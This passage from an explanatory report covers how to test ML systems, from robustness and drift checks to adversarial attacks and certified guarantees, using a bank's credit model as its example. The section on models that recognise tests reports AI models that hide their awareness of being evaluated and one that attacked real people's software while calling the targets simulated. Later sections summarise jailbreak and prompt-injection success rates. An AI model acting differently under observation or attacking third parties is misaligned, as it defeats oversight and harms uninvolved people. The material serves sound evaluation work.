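where cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, W_y is the list of weights for the token, and u is whatever the labelled concepts leave out. Suppose the token "risk" has a score of 3.1, of which 2.0 comes from the concept "late payment", 0.4 from other concepts and 0.7 from the remainder. These contributions are exact. If an engineer sets "late payment" to zero, the score falls to 1.1.

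To obtain the labels, the developers built software that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and marked where they occur in over a trillion tokens of text. The model also learned by filling in hidden tokens, so its training included many positions with no information. Attribution methods can therefore use a baseline that appeared in training, unlike the form with zero income and zero debts.

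Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance did not grow as the models got larger, and the developers' measures of interpretability improved. These results weaken the assumption that an interpretable language model must perform poorly, although a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards.

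The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation and does not explain how the earlier layers gave "late payment" a strength of 0.8 rather than 0.1. The accuracy of each label also depends on the software that assigned it. The bank could compare Steerling-8B with its present model on a few hundred past files, but it would still have to check important reasons by editing the files.

### Models that recognise tests

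All these methods, like any test, assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is examining it. That assumption has become less certain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

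One AISI test used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 such tests and observe no harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful behaviour under these conditions is probably below 0.3%. But if the thought of a test came up in 960 of the runs, only 40 show how the model behaves without it, and 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. If the thought seldom arises in everyday use, the 7% limit is the relevant one.

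The 96% does not by itself show that the model behaved differently. Considering a possibility is different from concluding that it is true, and the same thought may also arise in ordinary use. Evaluators need to know how much the thought changes the behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments on this by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Harmful covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test, and less common when they added it.

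It is unclear how much awareness of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic had a language model review internal measurements from its audits, and in 43% of transcripts the reviewer linked awareness of a test to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% also depends on tools for reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues regard their own negative result as a warning about using such tools for this purpose, where editing the prompt cannot check the answer.

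A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often claimed on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore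 advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model describes the situation as unreal in its reasoning.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Test results alone cannot settle the question, because either could produce the same good results. Researchers can help answer it by intervening on activations to suppress the internal signs of test awareness, then checking whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this purpose.

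AISI's figure comes from alignment evaluations, and a model that summarises loan files may rarely encounter anything like one. But the bank's test files could still differ from real ones in ways that affect the assistant, whether or not it recognises them as tests. Suppose 2 of 500 summaries of specially written test files leave out a missed payment, while staff find 11 such omissions in 500 randomly chosen summaries from daily work. The bank can run the 500 real files behind those summaries through its test set-up. If about 11 of the new summaries leave out a missed payment, the test files were probably too easy. If only about 2 do, something about the test set-up changes how the assistant behaves, and the bank should rely on the figure from daily work.

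## Testing behaviour under changed inputs and conditions

A model's accuracy on past data shows only how it performs under similar conditions, so organisations also need robustness tests. In daily use, application forms contain mistakes, employees word requests in unexpected ways, and suppliers change their software without consulting the organisation.

### The four parts of a robustness claim

Nobody can test the statement "our credit model is robust" until the bank specifies the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for judging the result. It could write its claim like this:

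| Part | The bank's claim |
|---|---|
| System | Version 7 of the credit model, with its data feed and the 8% cutoff |
| Behaviour | Applicants get the same decision as before |
| Condition | Each recorded income is wrong by a random amount of up to 5% |
| Criterion | At least 98% of decisions stay the same |

To test the claim, the bank could take 5,000 recent applications, alter each income by up to 5% and run the model again. If 60 decisions (1.2%) changed, the true rate would probably be between 0.9% and 1.5%, allowing for chance. That result would support the claim.

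The result applies only to errors of this kind. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that stays accurate when testers add random noise to the pictures. That does not show how accurate it would be with blur, fog or poor light. Similarly, the bank's test provides no evidence about missing incomes or monthly incomes entered as yearly ones.

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the academic literature and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 of the 2,890 records they found. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and each requirement had the support of at least 71% of respondents. Two practitioners pointed out that the list omitted models, data and software from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

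The survey shows that the requirements seem sensible to people in the field, but not that they lead to better audits, because nobody has yet tried them in a real one. Many respondents also had little experience. Some 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness.

### Errors and gaps in the data

Small mistakes in income mostly affect applicants close to the cutoff, which an average can hide. If 300 of the bank's 5,000 applicants had risk estimates between 7% and 9%, and all 60 changed decisions were in this group, then a small mistake changed the result for one in five borderline applicants. The bank might want a loan officer to review these cases, even though the model met the 98% criterion.

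The result of a test also depends on what the tester measures. If 30 approvals became refusals and 30 refusals became approvals, the approval rate would stay the same, and a tester who compared only approval rates would conclude that the errors had no effect.

To test how the software handles missing values, the bank can delete entries from complete applications. It should delete them in the pattern in which they go missing in practice. Suppose that self-employed people make up 10% of applicants but 70% of those without a recorded income, because they have no payslips. If the tester deletes incomes at random, only about 10% of the deleted incomes will belong to self-employed people. The test results could then look good even if the software fills in missing incomes badly for this group.

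### Rules that relate one output to another

Testers normally need to know the right answer to tell whether a model is wrong. This is a problem for a bank, which never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing the model's outputs with each other. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the tester changes an input according to a rule, runs the model on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

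Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, use three types of rule. If x is the original case, x′ is the changed case and ε is a small tolerance, the rules are:

- The output should not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε
- The output should not rise: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε
- The output should stay about the same: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

One more missed payment should not lower the bank's estimate of risk, and a higher income should not raise it. Listing the same two debts in the opposite order should not change the estimate. Tests for discrimination that swap a protected attribute, such as sex, also check that the result stays the same.

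Wu and colleagues tried the method on three models that predict heart disease, using records of 303 patients. The models ranked patients well, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.90, but they often broke the rules. The table shows how often each model lowered its risk estimate by more than the tolerance for the 61 patients in the test set:

| Change that should not lower the risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
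|---|---|---|---|
| Five more years of age | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Higher blood pressure | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Higher cholesterol | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| Greater ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace | 87% | 77% | 77% |

A violation shows that the model's output conflicts with the rule, but either could be wrong. No doctor had reviewed these rules, and a rule that holds for most patients may have exceptions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the logistic regression had learned relationships that conflict with medical knowledge, but the same pattern could also appear if somebody had swapped the labels for "disease" and "no disease" in the data. Either way, the AUC did not reveal the problem.

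The researchers also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the models. The AUCs changed by at most 0.007. The metamorphic test showed that something was wrong only because every altered reading fell outside the limits for plausible values, which left no patients to test. A simple check for negative blood pressures would also have found the fault.

### Rewordings that should not change the answer

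Rules of the third type are especially useful for language models, because people can word the same instruction in many ways. The bank's assistant should be equally likely to describe an applicant as high-risk whether a loan officer asks it to "summarise this file" or "write a summary of this file".

Experiments on earlier models found that changes to a prompt's formatting or wording had large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which changing only the formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, changed performance by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases. Rewording the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking, so an organisation that tested two models with a single wording could have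 chosen the worse one. In another experiment, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best wording than with the worst.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites tests in which even strong models did much worse with their least favourable prompt wording, which was often impossible to identify in advance. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that adjusting a prompt's vocabulary or grammar to suit the task could improve performance, based on tests of five models on 120 tasks with 3.24 million combinations of prompts and examples.

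Part of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring methods that rejected correct answers if they were worded unexpectedly. For instance, a program that looks for "2" may reject "two missed payments". The paper concludes that modern models are less sensitive to wording than researchers had believed.

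How much this matters to the bank depends on whether a person or a program reads the summaries. A loan officer will understand both "high-risk" and "likely to default". But if a program searches for the exact words "high-risk", a summary that uses different words for the same thing can cause the file to be handled wrongly. In that case the rigid scoring resembles actual use, and the failures it counts are real.

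Many testers now ask a second language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model may be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 50 prompts for such judges. Stricter instructions about the format of the verdict made different judges agree only slightly more often in prompts that the researchers wrote specifically to vary the strictness, though the effect had first seemed larger. The bank therefore can't rely on a strict format to make a judge dependable, and should have employees check a sample of the verdicts.

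### Data from another period or market

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Banks can test how such a shift affects a model by training it on older loans and trying it on newer ones whose outcomes they know.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,000 loans from 2016, using data from the US lending company LendingClub. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers by risk as accurately as the 2013 borrowers, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. However, 23.3% of the 2016 loans in the data defaulted, compared with 15.6% of the 2013 loans. The models' estimates of default risk were therefore too low for the 2016 loans, with an average error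 of 7 to 8 percentage points.

Shoeibi and colleagues removed most of this error by adding a constant to the log-odds of every estimate, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default. An increase in the default rate from 15.6% to 23.3% corresponds to a constant of about 0.5. If the bank's model underestimated risk by the same amount, an applicant with an estimate of 8% would have a true risk of about 12.5%. To keep the true risk below 8%, the bank would have to lower its cutoff to 5%. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of applicants, so an analyst who looked only at the ranking would miss the error.

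The correction relied on knowing how the 2016 loans had turned out, which a lender would not have known when it made them. The cause of the higher default rate is also unclear. The dataset includes only loans with a final outcome, and loans that default may reach one sooner than loans that customers repay on schedule, so the 2016 data could contain too many defaults.

Shoeibi and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect a change in how borrowers' features relate to default. They added artificial changes of three sizes to the 2016 data. Only the largest, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, produced a clear response, and only in one of the three kinds of model. The tests could therefore have missed a smaller change in the real data. Any bank can run this check, and without it, a negative result may mean only that the test was too weak.

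The same approach works for a different market. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on debt-consolidation loans and tested them on credit-card loans, and the ranking again held up. A bank that wants to lend in another country would need similar data from that country, and good results on one new group of borrowers would not guarantee good results on another.

A single comparison between two years also can't show how quickly a model goes out of date. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a table with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. It defines "decay" as the average score on the last period included in training minus the average score on later periods. If the bank's models had an average AUC of 0.78 on the last training period and 0.74 on later periods, the decay would be 0.04. But a bank that retrains every year should pay most attention to the results one year ahead,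 because it will have replaced the model before the later periods arrive.

### Faults in connected software

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks with the help of other software. They made some of the software time out or return errors. In other tests they rearranged data fields, altered the tools' interfaces or reworded the instructions. For each kind of change, they calculated

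R = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks under normal conditions and 81% with faulty tools scores 0.9. Most of the models recovered well from tool faults, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

The bank can run similar tests on its lending system. It could disconnect the service that supplies payment records and submit 100 applications. The software should wait or pass the cases to an employee. If it treats an unavailable record as one with no missed payments, the bank will approve people it would normally refuse. A subtler test would change the date format, which might cause the system to read a payment missed on 4 May as one missed on 5 April.

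Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing suspected failures of this kind and stating which connections between components are untested. For components from outside suppliers, the audit should identify what the system depends on, how a fault or change could affect it, and how limited access weakens the audit's conclusions. If the payment-records supplier refuses to let the bank simulate an outage, the bank can replace the connection with a dummy service that returns errors. This would show how the bank's own software reacts, but not how often the supplier's service fails.

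### Consistent errors

A system can be consistently wrong. A credit model that refused every applicant would pass any test that checks only whether decisions stay the same, because it would still refuse them if noise were added to the income figures or the debts were listed in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks both before and after a change gets a robustness score of 1. To measure consistency, they run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of successful runs. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1.

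These scores are therefore informative only alongside a measure of correctness. For example, the bank could report that its assistant mentions all missed payments in 97% of files, and that this figure stays above 95% for each of ten wordings of the request.

### Equally accurate models under stress

Models that perform equally well in ordinary tests can behave quite differently in stress tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found such differences even between models whose training differed only in the random seed. This happens because several patterns may fit the training data equally well, and the data does not determine which one a model will learn.

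One of the two credit models described earlier relied on missed payments, and the other on postcodes that correlated with them. If the bank tested both on people from a region where the correlation did not hold, the postcode model would do much worse.

Newer studies suggest that the size of such differences depends on the type of stress. In the heart disease experiment, the logistic regression and the random forest had similar AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90. But increasing a patient's age never lowered the logistic regression's estimate, while it lowered the random forest's estimate for a third of patients. In contrast, all three kinds of model in the LendingClub experiment ranked borrowers from 2016 about as well as those from 2013.

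Stress tests can help a bank choose between models with similar accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, goes further and uses doctors' experience to correct models that lack behaviour essential to the task. A bank could similarly require during training that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. It would still have to repeat its other stress tests after retraining, because the new model might have learned different patterns.

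### How much a clean result proves

By the rule of three, a system that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

The upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on whether the test cases are independent. Suppose the bank creates 1,000 test cases by altering 50 applications in 20 ways each. If a weakness usually affects all versions of an application or none of them, the bank has in effect run only 50 tests. The upper limit is then about 6%, or 60,000 mistakes in a million.

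The test cases must also resemble the cases the system handles in use. If only 20 of the 1,000 test applicants are self-employed, the failure rate for this group could be as high as 14% even if the test finds no failures. If 20% of the bank's real applicants are self-employed, failures in this group alone could affect 2.8% of all decisions.

The limit also becomes unreliable when developers tune a system to pass, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes they may already have done. If the bank corrects every failure and repeats the same 1,000 tests until the system passes them all, the final result shows only that it has fixed those cases. The bank needs a fresh sample to estimate how often the system will fail on new ones.

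*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how strongly a clean result supports one failure rate over another. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant leaves out missed payments in 1% of summaries or 0.5%. The chance of finding no omissions in 520 summaries is about 0.5% (0.99⁵²⁰) if the rate is 1%, and about 7.4% (0.995⁵²⁰) if the rate is 0.5%. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is good evidence for 0.5% over 1%.

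Clean results are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of 520 clean summaries are 59% and 77%, so the result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. For a clean result to favour the lower of two rates by a factor of K, the tester needs about

n = ln(K) / (p(1 − r))

tests, where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a factor of 10 requires about 4,600 tests. With rates a hundred times smaller, it requires 460,000.

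Harder tests can provide the same evidence with far fewer cases. Suppose a test makes 90% of faulty systems fail but only 10% of sound ones. A sound system is then nine times as likely to pass as a faulty one. If sound systems failed just as often as faulty ones, a pass would provide no evidence. Kaur therefore argues that testers should not judge a procedure only by how many failures it produces. Difficult tests, including deliberate attacks, help testers find out whether a system has a weakness, but the bank still needs a random sample from daily work to estimate how often that weakness will affect customers.

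### Monitoring and retesting

Robustness results become outdated as applicants, models and suppliers' software change, and monitoring can detect such changes between formal tests. A bank that uses a credit model can compare new applicants' features with those of earlier applicants as soon as applications arrive, but information about defaults takes months or years to accumulate.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a monitoring system on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. For numerical features, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's applicants earned less than €30,000 and 52% of this year's do, the gap at that income is 0.12, and the statistic is the largest such gap at any income. For categories, such as type of job, the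 system uses another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The overall drift score, D, is

D = 0.5 × average gap for numerical features + 0.5 × average divergence for categories

When D is low, the system does nothing. When D is moderate and the estimated probabilities have become inaccurate, it recalibrates the model, which adjusts the probabilities without changing how the model ranks applicants. When D is high, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if performance has become poor. Compared with retraining every year, this approach reduced retraining costs by about 73%, made performance steadier, and only slightly worsened the ranking. But Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same years they used to judge the results, so a bank that had to set them in advance might do less well.

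A bank would also need other alarms. If one of 20 numerical features shifts by 0.4 and the others stay the same, the average gap is only 0.02, so the bank should track its most important features separately. The system also takes no action when D is low, even if defaults have risen. This could happen at the start of a recession, when applicants report the same jobs and incomes but more of them are about to lose those jobs. The bank should therefore also watch for early missed payments on new loans.

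The bank can run the language assistant on the same 200 files every week with the same instructions. If the assistant usually leaves out a missed payment in about three summaries and suddenly does so in 14, the supplier may have changed the model. This test will not show whether the files in daily work have changed, so employees also need to check a random sample of recent summaries.

An alarm is only a reason to investigate, since an unusual week can trigger one without any lasting change. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend formal retests at planned intervals and after important events, such as retraining, a serious failure or the discovery of a new kind of attack. One of the practitioners they surveyed warned against retesting after every minor change. The bank can limit the work by repeating only the tests whose results a change could affect. If it lowers the cutoff from 8% to 7%, for example,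 different applicants become borderline, so it has to repeat the test with errors in income. It does not have to check again whether a missed payment ever lowers the estimated risk, because the model's estimates have not changed.

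## Worst-case tests and mathematical guarantees

Tests on typical inputs estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, but they are poor at finding the rare inputs that make it fail. Some people have a reason to look for those inputs. An applicant might try several descriptions of her income and debts until the bank's model approves one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

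### Random changes and the worst change

Suppose a bank uses a model that adds up 20 features, and approves anyone who scores above 0. One applicant scores 1.5. If every feature moves up or down by 0.1, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million. Most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by about 0.45. Only 211 combinations lower it by more than 1.5, and a tester who tried combinations at random would need about 5,000 attempts on average to find one. A tester who could see the model's weights would lower every feature, which reduces the score by 2 and reverses the decision.

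Random testing estimates average performance over likely changes to the input, while worst-case testing looks for the most damaging change within a set limit. For neural networks, gradients can guide this search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that small, deliberate changes can often reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even on tasks where the model normally outperforms people.

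When a search finds a weakness, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered input, but a search that finds none does not rule one out, because a different method or more effort might still find it.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) searched for weaknesses in credit models using data on about 396,000 LendingClub loans. They changed only details that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. Before any changes, a logistic regression identified 75.8% of the borrowers who defaulted. This fell to 65.0% under a search that could move each value by up to a tenth of its range. It fell to 56.2% under a search that had no fixed limit but looked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. A tenth of the range may be unrealistic for income, since the highest income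 in the raw data was about $8.7 million.

The result also depends on which changes the test allows. When Niewzwaag and colleagues let a search change any feature, it reduced the AUC to about 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 under the restrictions. *TabularBench* (2024) reports the opposite effect, with tests that ignored the constraints between features making models look more robust than they were. The difference may come from how testers count impossible applications, such as one whose monthly repayment does not match the size of the loan. Counting these as successful attacks makes a model look weaker than counting them as failed ones.

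### Defences that failed stronger tests

A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered cases to the training data. In the LendingClub experiment, this raised the logistic regression's AUC on altered applications to 0.947, above its 0.904 on unaltered ones. But altered applications should not be easier to judge. The model's results for borrowers who repaid were the same with and without the search, which suggests the search had changed only the defaulters' applications. The model had probably learned to treat the alterations themselves as a sign of default. The adversarially trained model also did slightly worse than the original on randomly corrupted data.

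Researchers have often announced defences that passed such tests and then failed against stronger ones, such as adaptive tests, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) finds that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. This stops a search that follows gradients but leaves the weakness in place. A credit model built from decision trees also stops such a search, even without a defence, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A bank that ran only a gradient-based search would therefore find nothing, however fragile the model was.

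Developers then began to run adaptive tests on their own defences, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, even though the developers of each had attempted adaptive testing. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that this kind of test cannot be fully automated. A bank that buys a model described as robust should ask who tried to break it, what they knew about the defence and how long they spent.

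### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Worst-case testing is even harder for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers testing image models could limit how much an attacker changed each pixel and count how many images were mislabelled. With a language model, an attacker can write anything, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Human experts also still found better attacks than automated searches did, so an automated search that found no attack was weak evidence of safety.

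Fixed tests still overstate how well defences work. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), harmful requests from a fixed test succeeded 9.7% of the time against the strongest defence, while adaptive attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 74.3% of the time without the defence, so it did help. Much of the increase from 9.7% to 45.0% came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the fixed test got past the defence on 11, repeated attempts without seeing the replies on 41, and attempts that adapted to the replies on 48.

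*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. But the adaptive tests used only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, while the fixed tests used 420, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

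The most advanced models have become harder to break, though not uniformly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found general ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but that this took increasing amounts of expert time for some models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. These failures prove that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have weaknesses, but the other two models may also have weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods and budget were not enough to find.

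Given these results, a bank whose assistant summarises applicants' documents can't rule out that somebody will write one that distorts the summary. A loan officer should therefore check important facts against the original file.

### Exact and bounding verification

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit, even one that no tester has thought of, alters the output. The slope limit described earlier gives one kind of certificate. If a score is far enough from the threshold and cannot change quickly, nearby cases must get the same decision.

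Given enough time, exact verification software determines whether any input within the limit changes the answer. Bounding methods are faster but less precise. They calculate a range that must contain every possible output and certify the decision if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range crosses the threshold, the result is inconclusive, even though the decision may be safe.

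Suppose that a tiny network has one input x, between 1 and 2, and approves when its score is above 0:

score = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x) − 0.4

The first term lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 2. A bounding method that treats them separately gives a lower bound of 2 − 2 − 0.4 = −0.4 for the score, so it cannot certify the approval. But both terms depend on the same x, and the score never falls below 0.6. The software can tighten the bound by splitting the range of x. For x between 1 and 1.5, the lower bound is 2 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and for x between 1.5 and 2 it is 3 − 2 − 0.4 = 0.6. Both are above 0, which proves that the network approves for every x between 1 and 2.

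The best current tools combine better bounds with this kind of splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.

The software that produces a proof can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and the tool in fourth place had 94. Computers also round numbers, so a case extremely close to the threshold can get different answers on different systems. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

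### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only black-box access, so a bank can use it with a neural network, decision trees or any other classifier. The certificate applies to a new model, which adds random noise to copies of each input and takes a majority vote of the original model's predictions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee for the most common form of the method.

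Let f be the bank's original model, which answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to every feature and runs f on each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed model, g, gives the most probable answer:

g(x) = the answer c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

If the most probable answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, then g gives the same answer for every case closer to x than

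R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f approves 90% of the noisy copies, so that pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The guarantee works because a small change to the application only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model f would lose the most approvals when the cloud moves by a distance d. It is a model that separates approvals from refusals with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its probability of approval after the move is

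Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, this is about 0.68 at a distance of 0.4 and falls to 0.5 at 0.64, where approval loses its majority. Every other model with the same pA keeps at least as many approvals. These probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The bank has to estimate pA because it cannot calculate it exactly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and another 10,000 to estimate its probability. It then replaces pA with a lower limit that has a 0.1% chance of being too high. If that limit is below 0.5, the smoothed model gives no answer.

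If f approved 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the lower limit would be about 0.89 and the radius about 0.61. With 180 approvals out of 200, the radius would be only about 0.45. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same answer, the radius could not exceed about 1.6. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies, and in every test the system resisted more actual attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Stronger attacks might have succeeded more often, so the gap does not show that the certificates were too pessimistic.

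### What a radius of 0.64 means for an applicant

Banks often standardise features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A distance of 1 then means one standard deviation in a single feature. Suppose the standard deviations are €20,000 for income, €10,000 for debts and 0.8 for missed payments, and the smoothed model approves an applicant with a radius of 0.64:

| Change to the application | Distance | Does the guarantee cover it? |
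|---|---|---|
| Income €12,000 lower | 0.60 | Yes |
| Income €10,000 lower and debts €5,000 higher | 0.71 | No |
| All 20 features change by 0.14 standard deviations | 0.63 | Yes |
| One more missed payment | 1.25 | No |

The model might still approve her after a change that the guarantee does not cover. But the limit covers a fairly large error in her income and excludes a single missed payment, which may not match the bank's view of which errors are small. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing that allow different limits in different directions. The bank could then use more noise for features that applicants often misstate. A small radius would still not cover a form that gives a monthly income as a yearly one.

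The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, g. If the bank continues to use f for its decisions, the certificate doesn't cover them, and f might even refuse this applicant. Switching to g would mean running f thousands of times per application. Many of the noisy copies would also contain impossible values, such as 1.3 missed payments or a negative debt, and f's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

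Finally, a certificate does not show that the answer is right. For example, a model that approves everybody has an unlimited radius. A larger radius is not always better, because a useful credit model must change its decision when the applicant's circumstances change enough.

### Certified accuracy and model size

Certified accuracy is the proportion of test cases that a model classifies correctly and for which researchers can prove that no change within the limit alters the answer. Recent results come from the verification competition, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents a design for neural networks with a strict slope limit. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of 1,000 kinds.

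| Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Each pixel by 10% of its range | 99.3% | 98.5% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel by 2/255 of its range | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel by 8/255 of its range | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
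| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
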